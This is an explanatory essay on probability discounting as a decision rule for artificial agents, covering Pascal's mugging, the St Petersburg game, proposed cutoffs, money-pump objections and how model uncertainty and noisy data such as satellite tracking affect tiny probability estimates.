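# Ignoring negligible probabilities as a decision rule for artificial agents

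## What the rule says and which problem it answers

Probability discounting is a family of rules for making decisions under risk. An agent that follows such a rule sets a very small cutoff, treats probabilities below it as zero, and then chooses among its options as usual. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton named it Nicolausian discounting after him in 2019. It already has some practical use. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* covers it as one of the decision theories in a tool for charitable donors.

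The rule amends expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, by letting an agent ignore probabilities below a cutoff. An agent that strictly follows the standard theory can give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something enormous, and the cutoff is meant to prevent this. Whether the rule is good enough to build into an artificial agent depends on seemingly minor details, such as what exactly has to be improbable before the agent may ignore it.

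### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an option as a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every outcome also has a utility, a number for how good or preferable it is. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives the standard theory in one line: a prospect X is at least as good as a prospect Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

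and the sum runs over every outcome o that X might have.

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen's essay for general readers, compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts for one unit of utility, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so expected utility theory favours B. Many people would agree. But B is also worth 10 if it has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, or a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27. An expected utility maximizer would let one person die for that last chance. Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero, however small, any sure good is worse than that probability of some sufficiently great good.

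An option is often easier to describe by states, meaning ways the world might be that settle what each option yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelette. Adding the egg makes a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out makes a small omelette in both states. Because one outcome can cover several states, a cutoff on outcomes may discard different possibilities from a cutoff on states.

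### Pascal's mugging

The modern form of the problem comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill more people than could be written out in digits even using every atom in the universe. Yudkowsky posed this as a question about machines. A person would laugh and keep the money, but a program that multiplies probabilities by utilities has no instinct to dismiss the threat unless someone programs one in.

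*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) gives the story simpler numbers. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, or 1 util. Pascal's utility is unbounded and increases linearly with happy days. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) to the mugger having magic powers and using them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 utils, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

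Pascal would face the same problem if he were more sceptical. If losing his wallet reduces his utility by c and the mugger delivers the reward with probability p, the deal has positive expected utility whenever the reward exceeds c/p, which is finite for every p above zero. Had Pascal put the probability at 10^-30, the mugger would have needed to promise slightly more than 10^30 happy days, which he could have done just as easily. Razdan points out in *Bounding the Long Tail* that the same arithmetic could induce an autonomous system to disclose secrets or cause physical harm.

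One natural reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, raising the reward doesn't make the offer more attractive. Bostrom's Pascal tries this reply early on, when he rates a payment of 20,000 livres as much less likely than one of 100. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep whatever promise he makes, however extravagant. Once Pascal names a positive number, the probability can't fall below it, however much the mugger raises the reward. Pascal could refuse to set such a minimum, and Kosonen cites the philosopher Baumann as arguing that he should. Yudkowsky worried that Solomonoff induction, a well-known formal method of assigning probabilities, doesn't make the probability fall fast enough. It favours hypotheses that a short program can describe, and these include some that involve gigantic numbers.

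Another reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. As Yudkowsky noted, they would have to cancel exactly. Otherwise, even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by the enormous stake, would outweigh every other consideration.

### The St Petersburg game and Bernoulli's proposal

The remedy is some three centuries older than the mugger. In 1713 Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort a puzzle about a die, which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer later simplified to a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. (Modern versions start at 2.) The expected payment is

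½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which has no finite total. So a player who maximizes expected winnings should pay any finite fee for one game, despite a three-in-four chance of winning two coins or fewer.

The St. Petersburg game poses a problem even though nobody has an infinite bank. Every prize in the game is finite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits Hájek and Smithson with the observation that any nonzero probability of a genuine offer makes the expected utility infinite. An agent with unbounded utility therefore still faces the problem when it is fairly sure that the casino is lying.

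Bernoulli wrote to Montmort in February 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, trans. Richard Pulskamp, 2013). Cramer instead thought, in 1728, that beyond a certain fortune more money makes no difference to a sensible person. If every prize above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) counts as 2^24, the game is worth 13 coins.

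Bernoulli was not satisfied, and replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, so they never consider how much they would enjoy a vast fortune. Someone who dismisses the chance of winning 20 coins, he reasoned, must also dismiss the chance of winning 32 or more, which has a total probability of 1/32. That person therefore treats a probability of 1/32 as zero, which makes the game worth 2 coins. When Bernoulli repeated the calculation in 1732, he got 2½ coins, because this time he counted the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32.

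He also conceded that nobody could fix the limit precisely, since there is no reason to treat 1/100 as zero but not 1/99. Cramer agreed, telling Bernoulli that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would content him, but could never fix the point at which a probability counts as zero.

### The rule as a procedure

A designer must make three choices to turn Bernoulli's remark into a rule a program can run. The first is the cutoff, t. Bernoulli's example implies 1/32, and Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in 1777. The designer must also specify whether the program ignores a probability of exactly t.

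Versions of the rule also differ in what the agent compares with the threshold t. In naive discounting, the agent compares the probability of each outcome with t, and in state discounting it compares the probability of each state. In tail discounting, it ranks the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability t from each end. Under a policy-level rule, the agent applies the cutoff once to its whole plan of action instead of to each choice.

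Versions of the rule also differ in how they treat the negligible probabilities. Naive discounting drops them and rescales the rest to sum to one. Stochastic discounting keeps them but limits the value of extreme outcomes, counting each as no higher (or lower) than the most extreme level that the agent reaches with probability at least the threshold t. Lexical discounting applies naive discounting first and uses ordinary expected utility only to break ties.

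Cramer's coin game shows how much this matters in a simple case. In the table, t = 1/32, a probability of exactly 1/32 is not ignored, and one coin counts as one unit of utility.

| Treatment | Value of the game, in coins |
|---|---|
| No cutoff | Infinite |
| Drop prizes less likely than t and count them as paying nothing (Bernoulli, 1732) | 2.50 |
| Naive discounting | 2.58 |
| Tail discounting | 2.63 |
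| Stochastic discounting | 3.50 |

State discounting also gives 2.58 if the states are the possible numbers of tosses, because each number corresponds to one prize. The figures are close here, but they need not be. A shuffled deck of cards has about 8 × 10^67 equally likely orders, so an agent that naively discounted each order would have no probability left to rescale.

All of these versions work against the mugger as long as t is above 10^-16. Pascal weighs a certain loss of 1 util against, at most, a reward that he has clipped to an ordinary size, so he keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

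### Conditions on preference

Much of the argument about these versions concerns which conditions on preference they violate. Each condition corresponds to something a designer would want from an agent.

Under the principle of statewise dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. An agent that violates this principle will turn down an improvement that makes no state worse. An agent that ignores probabilities below a cutoff can violate it, because the improvement may lie in a state whose probability the agent has rounded to zero. Ordinary expected utility also ignores such improvements, but only in states whose probability really is zero.

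Stochastic dominance compares options only by their probabilities of reaching each level of value. One option is better than another if its probability is at least as high for every level and higher for some level. In one of Kosonen's examples, an option that saves either one life or three, with a 50% chance of each, is better than one that saves either one or two with the same chances. Engineers can test an agent for stochastic dominance from the distribution of its results, without knowing which state produced each result.

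Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that violates it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves it with no best option among the three.

Independence requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a lottery between X and some third thing Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same chance of Z. This lets the agent plan for each possible future separately and keep to the plan when it gets there. But mixing X and Y with Z lowers the probabilities of their outcomes, which can push an outcome below the cutoff and change the agent's preference. Kosonen regards independence as an especially hard problem for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

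Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. This rules out any outcome so good or bad that even the slightest chance of it overrides everything else. A designer might also want continuity in a looser sense, where a small error in an estimate does not reverse a decision. A cutoff can violate this, because the agent counts an outcome in full if its probability is just above t and ignores it if its probability is just below.

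John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy completeness (the agent can compare any two prospects), transitivity, independence and continuity. So a rule that departs from expected utility must break at least one of these four axioms. Defenders of the axioms say that an agent that breaks them is open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than if it had refused them all.

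### Must an agent ignore tiny probabilities, or may it?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that expected utility maximizers who face the St Petersburg game or Pascal's mugging will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and close to death. He concludes that they should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever utilities are attached to them.

The expected utility calculation already includes the high probability of ruin, as a committed maximizer will point out. But one traditional defence of the calculation is that maximizing gives better results in the long run, and Kosonen describes a case where it does not. Every fifty years Satan offers to toss a coin. Heads brings bliss on an unimaginable scale, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torture. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one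 in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If the bliss is great enough, a maximizer with unbounded utility accepts every time, even though refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. The long-run argument therefore cannot show that an agent should always maximize expected utility, so the case for always doing so has to rest on the axioms.

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas J. J. Smith makes the weaker claim that rationality does not require an agent to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Agents following decision theory already ignore outcomes of probability zero. Smith argues that no norm that mentions an exact value can require infinite precision, so an agent may also ignore outcomes whose probabilities are within some tolerance of zero. The tolerance may differ from one lottery to the next, which matters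 because a single universal threshold would seem to let an agent ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

Smith's main target was the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. Its expected value depends on the order in which one adds the terms. Ignoring the improbable outcomes leaves a finite list of terms, which have the same total in any order.

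The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback of Smith's rule, which permits agents to ignore negligible probabilities but does not require it. An agent that declines to ignore them can still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game without being irrational by Smith's standard. This matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because the designer decides whether the agent uses the cutoff and only needs assurance that building one in is not a mistake. But Smith does not say what the threshold should be. It varies with the lottery and the agent, so a program needs a procedure for setting it.

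### Bounded utility

A designer can also stop the mugger by Cramer's approach of bounding utility, so the mugging alone is no reason to prefer Bernoulli's. Bounded utility means that every outcome has a utility between −M and M, for some finite number M. This is the orthodox position in decision theory. If utility had no upper limit, someone could construct a St Petersburg game worth more than any finite prize, which would violate the continuity axiom. The standard axioms therefore imply a bound, at least where they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

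Cramer's approach also needs a specific number, because a bound on utility is useful only if it is fairly tight. In Bostrom's example, Pascal has a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver the reward, and he stands to lose 1 util. He is safe only if no reward can be worth more than 10^16 utils.

Bounding utility also causes problems in ethics. Suppose the upper limit is 100, and saving some very large number of people already has a utility of 99.9. Then saving them for certain is better than a 99.8% chance of saving any larger number, because 0.998 × 100 is only 99.8. Kosonen describes worse cases. Near the upper limit, a 50% chance of adding a huge number of happy lives can fail to make up for an equal chance of one extra headache. Near the lower limit, a chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of additional miserable lives. An agent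 that cares about total well-being but has bounded utility will also sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Razdan adds that some goals have no natural saturation point, and that bounding them changes what the agent values to preserve the theory of how it should choose. A cutoff doesn't change those values. The agent can care about the billionth life as much as the first, but it ignores chances of saving it that fall below the cutoff.

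## Where to set the cutoff

Proposed cutoffs range from 1/64 to about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The search for a number began before the St Petersburg game. In a treatise published in 1713, Jakob Bernoulli called something morally certain if nobody could perceive the difference between its probability and complete certainty. He wanted magistrates to set the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that judges had a fixed reference point and could not favour one side. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) suggests that Jakob's nephew Nicolaus designed the St Petersburg game to find such a limit for games of chance.

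The table lists later proposals. The figures come from Neugebauer, from Kosonen, and from an English translation of Buffon by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*.

| Proposer | Cutoff | Benchmark | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1/64 | A prize in the St Petersburg game | Per game |
| Jean d'Alembert | 1/128 | A prize in the St Petersburg game | Per game |
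| Buffon | 1/10,000 | A man of 56 dying | Per day |
| Daniel Bernoulli, answering Buffon | 1/100,000 | A healthy man dying | Per day |
| Condorcet | 1/144,768 | The gap between a man's risk of dying at 47 and at 37 | Per day |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | About as likely as 51 tails in a row | Per possibility |

Safety regulators also work with very small probabilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts from an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million when it sets clean-up goals for contaminated land. American and European airworthiness guidance allows a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft's systems only if its average probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Per hour, the cancer figure is some 600 times stricter than the aircraft one, even though the stated probability is a thousand times higher, because it is spread over the roughly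 600,000 hours in a 70-year lifetime.

Both figures are limits on how probable a harm may be, not cutoffs in Bernoulli's sense. An aircraft maker has to work out how likely a failure is before it can show that the failure falls below the limit. Each limit also applies to a known kind of harm, whereas an agent that discounts small probabilities ignores them however much is at stake.

### What sensible people ignore

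Buffon looked for his cutoff in mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next day. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow. Buffon reasoned that, since no fear is stronger than the fear of death, no event that is equally or less likely should cause anyone hope or fear. He would have bet at even odds that a man who bought a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks would die before he won.

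Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but thought it pointed to a cutoff of 1/100,000, because the tables included people who were already ill and who presumably did worry. Buffon conceded only that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1.

Buffon also considered a more awkward objection, that a man who receives a valuable deposit from a friend will record it in a note the same day in case he dies. Buffon replied that the man does this out of honesty towards the owner and for the owner's peace of mind, not because he fears death. That reply is not much help to the designer of an AI agent, which is looking after other people's interests most of the time.

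Some experimental evidence suggests that people ignore much larger probabilities than Buffon did. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for shortened versions of the St Petersburg game, each with a different maximum prize. They offered the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, and he concluded that they were neglecting outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less.

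Yet people prepare for much less likely events. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. The risk on a typical flight is perhaps 1/10,000 to 1/100,000, but pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Governments and scientists look for dangerous asteroids, although the chance of a "planet killer" collision is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century. Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, but leaves open what to do about a risk of one in 10^60.

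People can neglect a probability of 1/64 when a few euros are at stake and prepare for one of 1/100,000 when the stake is an airliner. It is hard to infer a single cutoff from this behaviour, because which probabilities people neglect seems to depend on the stakes, which the agent is supposed to ignore when it applies a cutoff.

Buffon's number also works badly for an agent that acts much more often than a person. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a day, each with a 1/10,000 chance of causing serious harm. If it treats each of those harms as impossible, it will cause about 100 of them a day.

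### What an agent can expect in its lifetime

Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, proposes a cutoff that takes the number of decisions into account. The argument starts from the long-run defence of expected utility, which fails for bets that are too unlikely to average out. Someone who accepted a bet with a 10^-21 chance of paying off every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion bets, and would almost certainly never win. Sotala's first definition is therefore that an agent may ignore a probability p if

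(number of deals with that probability in the agent's lifetime) × p < 1

In one worked example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three actions it can repeat. The utility of action B involves Graham's number, which is far too large to write out.

| Action | Time needed | Expected utility each time | Chance of paying off | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
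| A | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^(Graham's number) | 10^-14 | 3.3 × 10^-12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 1/100 | 2 | 4,000 |

An ordinary expected utility maximizer would spend its whole life on B. Sotala's agent expects far less than one payoff from B, so it treats B as worthless and chooses C.

Sotala concedes that the 1 on the right of the inequality is probably too high, since most people expect fewer than one serious car crash in their lives and should still wear seat belts. A more cautious agent could ignore a risk only once the expected number fell to, say, 0.001. But Sotala found no objective way to choose that figure, so the designer still has to pick an arbitrary cutoff, now for the expected number of events instead of the probability.

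For an agent with many copies, it also matters whether each copy counts only the deals in its own lifetime or those of all the copies. A commenter on Sotala's post describes an inverse lottery in which 10,000 people take tickets. Each receives $1, except for one randomly chosen loser who must pay $20,000. Suppose the players are 10,000 copies of the same agent, and each plays once. A copy that counts only its own deals has a 1/10,000 chance of losing, so it ignores the risk and takes a ticket. Together the copies gain $9,999 and lose $20,000. If they pool their deals, they expect exactly one loss, so they take it into account.

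Pooling seems clearly better, but it makes the cutoff depend on how many copies are running. An agent that makes a million decisions a day for a year could ignore probabilities below 1 in 365 million, if all the decisions involved similar risks. With 10,000 copies, the cutoff would be 1 in 3.65 trillion. Switching off most of the copies would therefore make the rest less careful. Sotala finds it intuitive that someone who may die soon should care less about very unlikely outcomes. That attitude is less attractive in an agent that is due for shutdown in an hour and could harm people who will still be there afterwards.

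### Personal choice and context

According to Kosonen, Monton thinks that the cutoff is subjective within reason, so no single number is right for everybody. This is plausible for a person deciding how much of their own money to risk, but a designer who builds a cutoff into an agent chooses it for every copy and for everyone the agent affects. Jakob Bernoulli's suggestion that a public authority set the number fits that situation better. The authority could pick a number without claiming to have discovered it, as long as it also specified the unit, such as per decision or per year. It would have little theory to guide its choice. Hey and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought there was usually no good theoretical reason to choose 10^-5 over 10^-10.

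The cutoff could also vary with context. Smith's tolerance can differ from one lottery to the next, and the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a scale of limits. A designer might also tie the cutoff to the agent's own failure rate. The stakes are the obvious basis for varying it, given how people treat coin games and airliners. But if the cutoff falls quickly enough as the promised reward rises, the mugger can bring the offer's probability back above it by promising more.

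Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the cutoff vary with context doesn't fix the rule, because every precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity.

### Just above and just below

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) concludes that there seems to be no cutoff that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. For example, if the cutoff is 0.00001 and utility is unbounded, the agent will still give up any sure good, however large, for a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently great. That long shot is hardly less objectionable than one with a probability of 0.00001.

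Monton's cutoff is 5 × 10^-16. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal puts the mugger's chance of delivering at 10^-16, so under this cutoff he would ignore it and keep his wallet. If he put the chance ten times higher, at 10^-15, he would hand the wallet over, provided the mugger promised enough. A higher cutoff would protect him in that case too, but he would also ignore more of the risks that sensible people insure against.

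Beckstead and Thomas identify a problem they call threshold timidity. To the agent, a prize with a probability below the cutoff is never better than one with a probability above it, however much larger the first prize is and however close the two probabilities are. In their example, one option would improve 10^80 lives, with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the cutoff. The agent considers it no better than an option that would improve a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher.

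The same thing happens with harms, which seems worse. Near the cutoff, the agent regards a chance of 10^80 people suffering for a year as no worse than a very slightly higher chance of one person suffering for an hour. If it had to choose between two such plans, it could pick the one that risked the catastrophe because that risk fell below the cutoff.

### The Continuity Money Pump

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that an agent of this kind can be exploited because it violates continuity. The one-step trade that exploits the violation, the Continuity Money Pump, adapts a case by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. As an illustration, the agent could use naive discounting with a cutoff of 1/10,000, ignoring only probabilities below it.

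Suppose ticket A gives a 1/10,000 chance of a prize worth a million utils, and otherwise nothing. The agent counts that chance in full, so it values the ticket at 100 utils. Now suppose the agent has only a 999,999-in-a-million chance of receiving ticket A, and otherwise gets nothing. Its overall chance of the prize is then 0.0000999999, which is just below the cutoff, so it values this chance at zero.

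An exploiter now offers ticket A outright for 50 utils. The agent accepts because 100 − 50 = 50 is greater than zero. But it would have received ticket A anyway in all but one case in a million, so buying it raises the chance of the prize by only one in 10 billion. An expected utility maximizer would value that increase at 0.0001 utils, so the agent has paid 500,000 times too much. The exploiter can make the case where the agent would not have received the ticket as rare as it likes and still charge 50 utils.

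This violates continuity. Ticket A is better than ticket A minus 50 utils, which is better than nothing, but no mixture of ticket A with nothing is better than ticket A minus 50 utils, because any mixing lowers the probability of the prize below the cutoff.

An agent that ignores probabilities of exactly t and counts only those above it avoids this violation, but Kosonen shows that it breaks a related condition, mixture continuity. If a prize is great enough, every chance of it above t is better than some modest sure good, but a chance of exactly t is not, so there is no lowest chance at which the prize becomes at least as good. The exploiter can still run the pump with a ticket whose probability is very slightly above t.

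Kosonen considers this pump less worrying than the one for independence, because the agent gets a small rise in the probability of a good outcome for its money. An expected utility maximizer with unbounded utility is also open to schemes that are arbitrarily close to a certain loss, as Pascal's mugging shows, but it will not pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability. An agent with a cutoff will, so a rule meant to make it disregard tiny probabilities makes it care a great deal about tiny differences between them. The agent cannot protect itself by planning ahead, because the pump involves only one choice.

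### A vague or gradual cutoff

One reply is that the cutoff is vague. Perhaps 1/10,000 is neither clearly negligible nor clearly significant, just as some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly short. Kosonen allows that this might help somewhat. It helps a programmer less than a philosopher, though, because a program has to accept or refuse the exploiter's offer, and whatever it does at each probability amounts to a precise rule. If it treats the options as incomparable instead, its preferences are incomplete and it still needs some way to choose.

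A designer could imitate vagueness by having the agent draw its cutoff at random for each decision, say between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000. This works well against the pump. The agent gives up 50 utils only if the cutoff falls between its current chance and the one on offer, which happens about once in a million attempts. Otherwise it either counts both chances or ignores both, and refuses the trade. But the agent will treat the same gamble differently on different occasions. About half the time it will count a 1/10,000 chance in full, and then a large enough prize will still outweigh everything else.

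The other reply is to phase probabilities out gradually, which Kosonen calls regressive discounting. The agent reduces probabilities just above the cutoff, but not to zero. It would then pay less for ticket A. If it treated a probability of 1/10,000 as one in a million, for example, the ticket would be worth 1 util instead of 100. But the exploiter can compensate by raising the prize to 100 million utils, which makes the ticket worth 100 utils again.

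A smoother version does better. Suppose the agent counts probabilities up to 1/10,000 as zero, counts those above 2/10,000 in full, and counts any probability in between as twice the amount by which it exceeds 1/10,000. The weight it gives to a probability then has no jumps. To raise its chance of a million utils by one in 10 billion, it will give up at most 0.0002 utils, twice what an expected utility maximizer would give up.

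That removes the extreme overpayment but not the underlying difficulty. A commenter on Sotala's post wondered whether smoothing would help with a harm that far outweighs everything else the agent cares about. With a lifetime of 80 years, Sotala's agent would devote itself entirely to preventing such a harm if it happened every 79.99 years, but ignore it if it happened every 80.01. The commenter considered gradually reducing the harm's weight as its expected count fell from 1 to 0.01, but realized that this would only move the jump to perhaps once in 8,000 years. If the agent gives a probability any nonzero weight, however small, a large enough stake will make up for it.

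The commenter concluded that bounded utility, or something like it, was needed after all. A bound would limit the loss, because the excess utility the agent gives up at a sharp cutoff is at most roughly the cutoff times the largest prize. With Monton's cutoff and a maximum of a million utils, that is half a billionth of a util. But as Kosonen points out, the bound makes the cutoff redundant, because an expected utility maximizer with the same bound would never give up more than that for a chance below the cutoff either.

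## How well an agent can know that a probability is tiny

Wherever a designer sets the cutoff, the agent has to compare it with an estimated probability. An estimate of one in a billion can easily be too low by a factor of thousands, mainly because the model behind it may be wrong.

### When the model may be wrong

Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong, in which case the true figure is one in a hundred. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for combining such numbers. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound, then

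P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

which in this case is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-2 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

The overall probability is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the model's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so refining the model until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore this catastrophe if it used the model's figure alone, but not if it included the chance that the model is wrong.

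Estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Checking the calculation isn't enough, because a mistake can also lie in the background theory or in how someone applied it.

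The probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails is usually harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, which gives a total probability of about one in a million instead of one in 100,000. An agent whose cutoff lies between those two figures would ignore the risk or act on it based on little more than a guess.

A mistake matters more if it made the estimate too low than if it made it too high, because the true probability can be at most one in a billion below an estimate of one in a billion but could be far above it. A second, independent argument reduces this problem, though it can't remove it, since no argument is perfectly reliable. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability in the example drops to about one in 90 million.

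Some published discussions of risk involve far smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be far greater than the estimate itself. Even Monton's cutoff, about 5 × 10^-16, is so low that few physical hazards would fall below it once the agent had allowed for mistakes. That makes the cutoff safer, but also less useful against Pascal's mugger. If the agent grants even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has misunderstood physics in just the way the mugger needs, that probability exceeds the cutoff, and the agent can no longer use the cutoff to dismiss the mugger's claim.

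### Rounding down because the evidence is coarse

In the Rethink Priorities essay, Hayley Clatterbuck starts from the same kind of ignorance and argues that it can justify rounding a probability down to zero. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about probabilities also has limited resolution, and if it can't distinguish two probabilities, an agent may treat them as equal when making a decision. For very unlikely outcomes, the range that the evidence allows often includes zero, so the agent may treat the probability as zero.

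Clatterbuck contrasts this with rounding down as a rule of choice, where the agent ignores small probabilities even if it knows them exactly. The best argument for that version is Monton's, that in many cases an agent that maximizes expected value will probably end up worse off than one that ignores small probabilities. For example, a gamble with a 0.1% chance of winning a million and a 99.9% chance of losing 10 has an expected value of 990.01. A maximizer would choose it over a certain 990 and would probably lose 10, while many people would sensibly take the 990.

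The two versions give different answers in the standard cases. In the St Petersburg game, the player knows the odds, including the 1/2^100 chance that the first head comes on the hundredth toss, so coarse evidence is no reason to ignore that chance. Unless the player doubts the coin or the casino, only the rule of choice limits what the player should pay. The argument from evidence works better against the mugger. Keeping the wallet might lead to meeting a second mugger who offers twice as much, and nobody has evidence fine enough to compare the probability of gaining that way with the probability that the first mugger will keep his promise.

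The rule of choice does badly when a small chance is both known and important. Suppose a missile has exactly a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone. An agent with a cutoff of one in 100 million sees no point in firing it. Offered two free launchers, the agent has no reason to prefer the one with twice the chance of success. Clatterbuck's version avoids this problem because the evidence here is precise.

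Her version has more trouble if the evidence shows only that the missile's chance of success lies between zero and one in 900 million. Buying it might be worthwhile at the top of that range but wasteful at the bottom. Clatterbuck thinks such cases cast the most doubt on rounding down. She replies that the agent may pick any probability within the range for practical reasons, and should pick a high one here because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth. Rounding down is more reasonable when either mistake could be equally serious, for instance if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

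That is sensible advice, but it gives up much of what made a cutoff attractive, because whether the agent ignores a probability then depends on the stakes, which the mugger can raise. Clatterbuck also notes that an agent which always gives some credence to a model where the outcome is impossible will always have zero in its range. It could therefore always round down, and a programmer would need to specify when it should. She mentions one alternative that needs no cutoff, in which a Bayesian agent adjusts a poorly supported estimate towards what is normal for similar cases, and adjusts it more when the evidence is weaker.

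### Probability dilution

Poor evidence can also push a probability below the cutoff without anyone deciding to round it down. Satellite operators calculate the probability that two objects in orbit will collide, and may move a satellite if it is too high. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, study probability dilution, in which noisier tracking data lower the calculated probability.

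Suppose the data suggest that two satellites will pass each other at a distance of five times their combined radius. If the data are very precise, the calculated probability of a collision is close to zero. It rises as the uncertainty grows, reaching about 1.5% when the uncertainty is 3.5 times the combined radius, then falls to about 0.12% when the uncertainty is 20 times the combined radius. It falls because the calculation spreads the probability over a larger area, while the area that would mean a collision stays the same size.

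For a given level of uncertainty, the calculated probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit. If R is the combined radius and S is the uncertainty, equal in both directions, that maximum is

1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

When S is ten times R, the calculated probability of a collision can't exceed 0.5%, so an operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. A NASA team treats probabilities above 0.044% as high risk, and Balch and colleagues worked out how often that threshold would detect a real head-on collision.

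| Uncertainty, as a multiple of combined radius | Highest probability the calculation can give | Chance of flagging a real collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 64.8% |
| More than 33.74 | Less than 0.044% | 0% |

With a combined radius of five metres, the threshold stops working once the uncertainty exceeds about 170 metres. Uncertainties are usually in the hundreds of metres, and can grow to kilometres more than a week ahead. A lower threshold would also fail if the uncertainty were large enough. The NASA team ignores probabilities below one in 10 million, but by the formula above, the calculated probability of even a certain collision would fall below that level once the uncertainty passed about 11 km.

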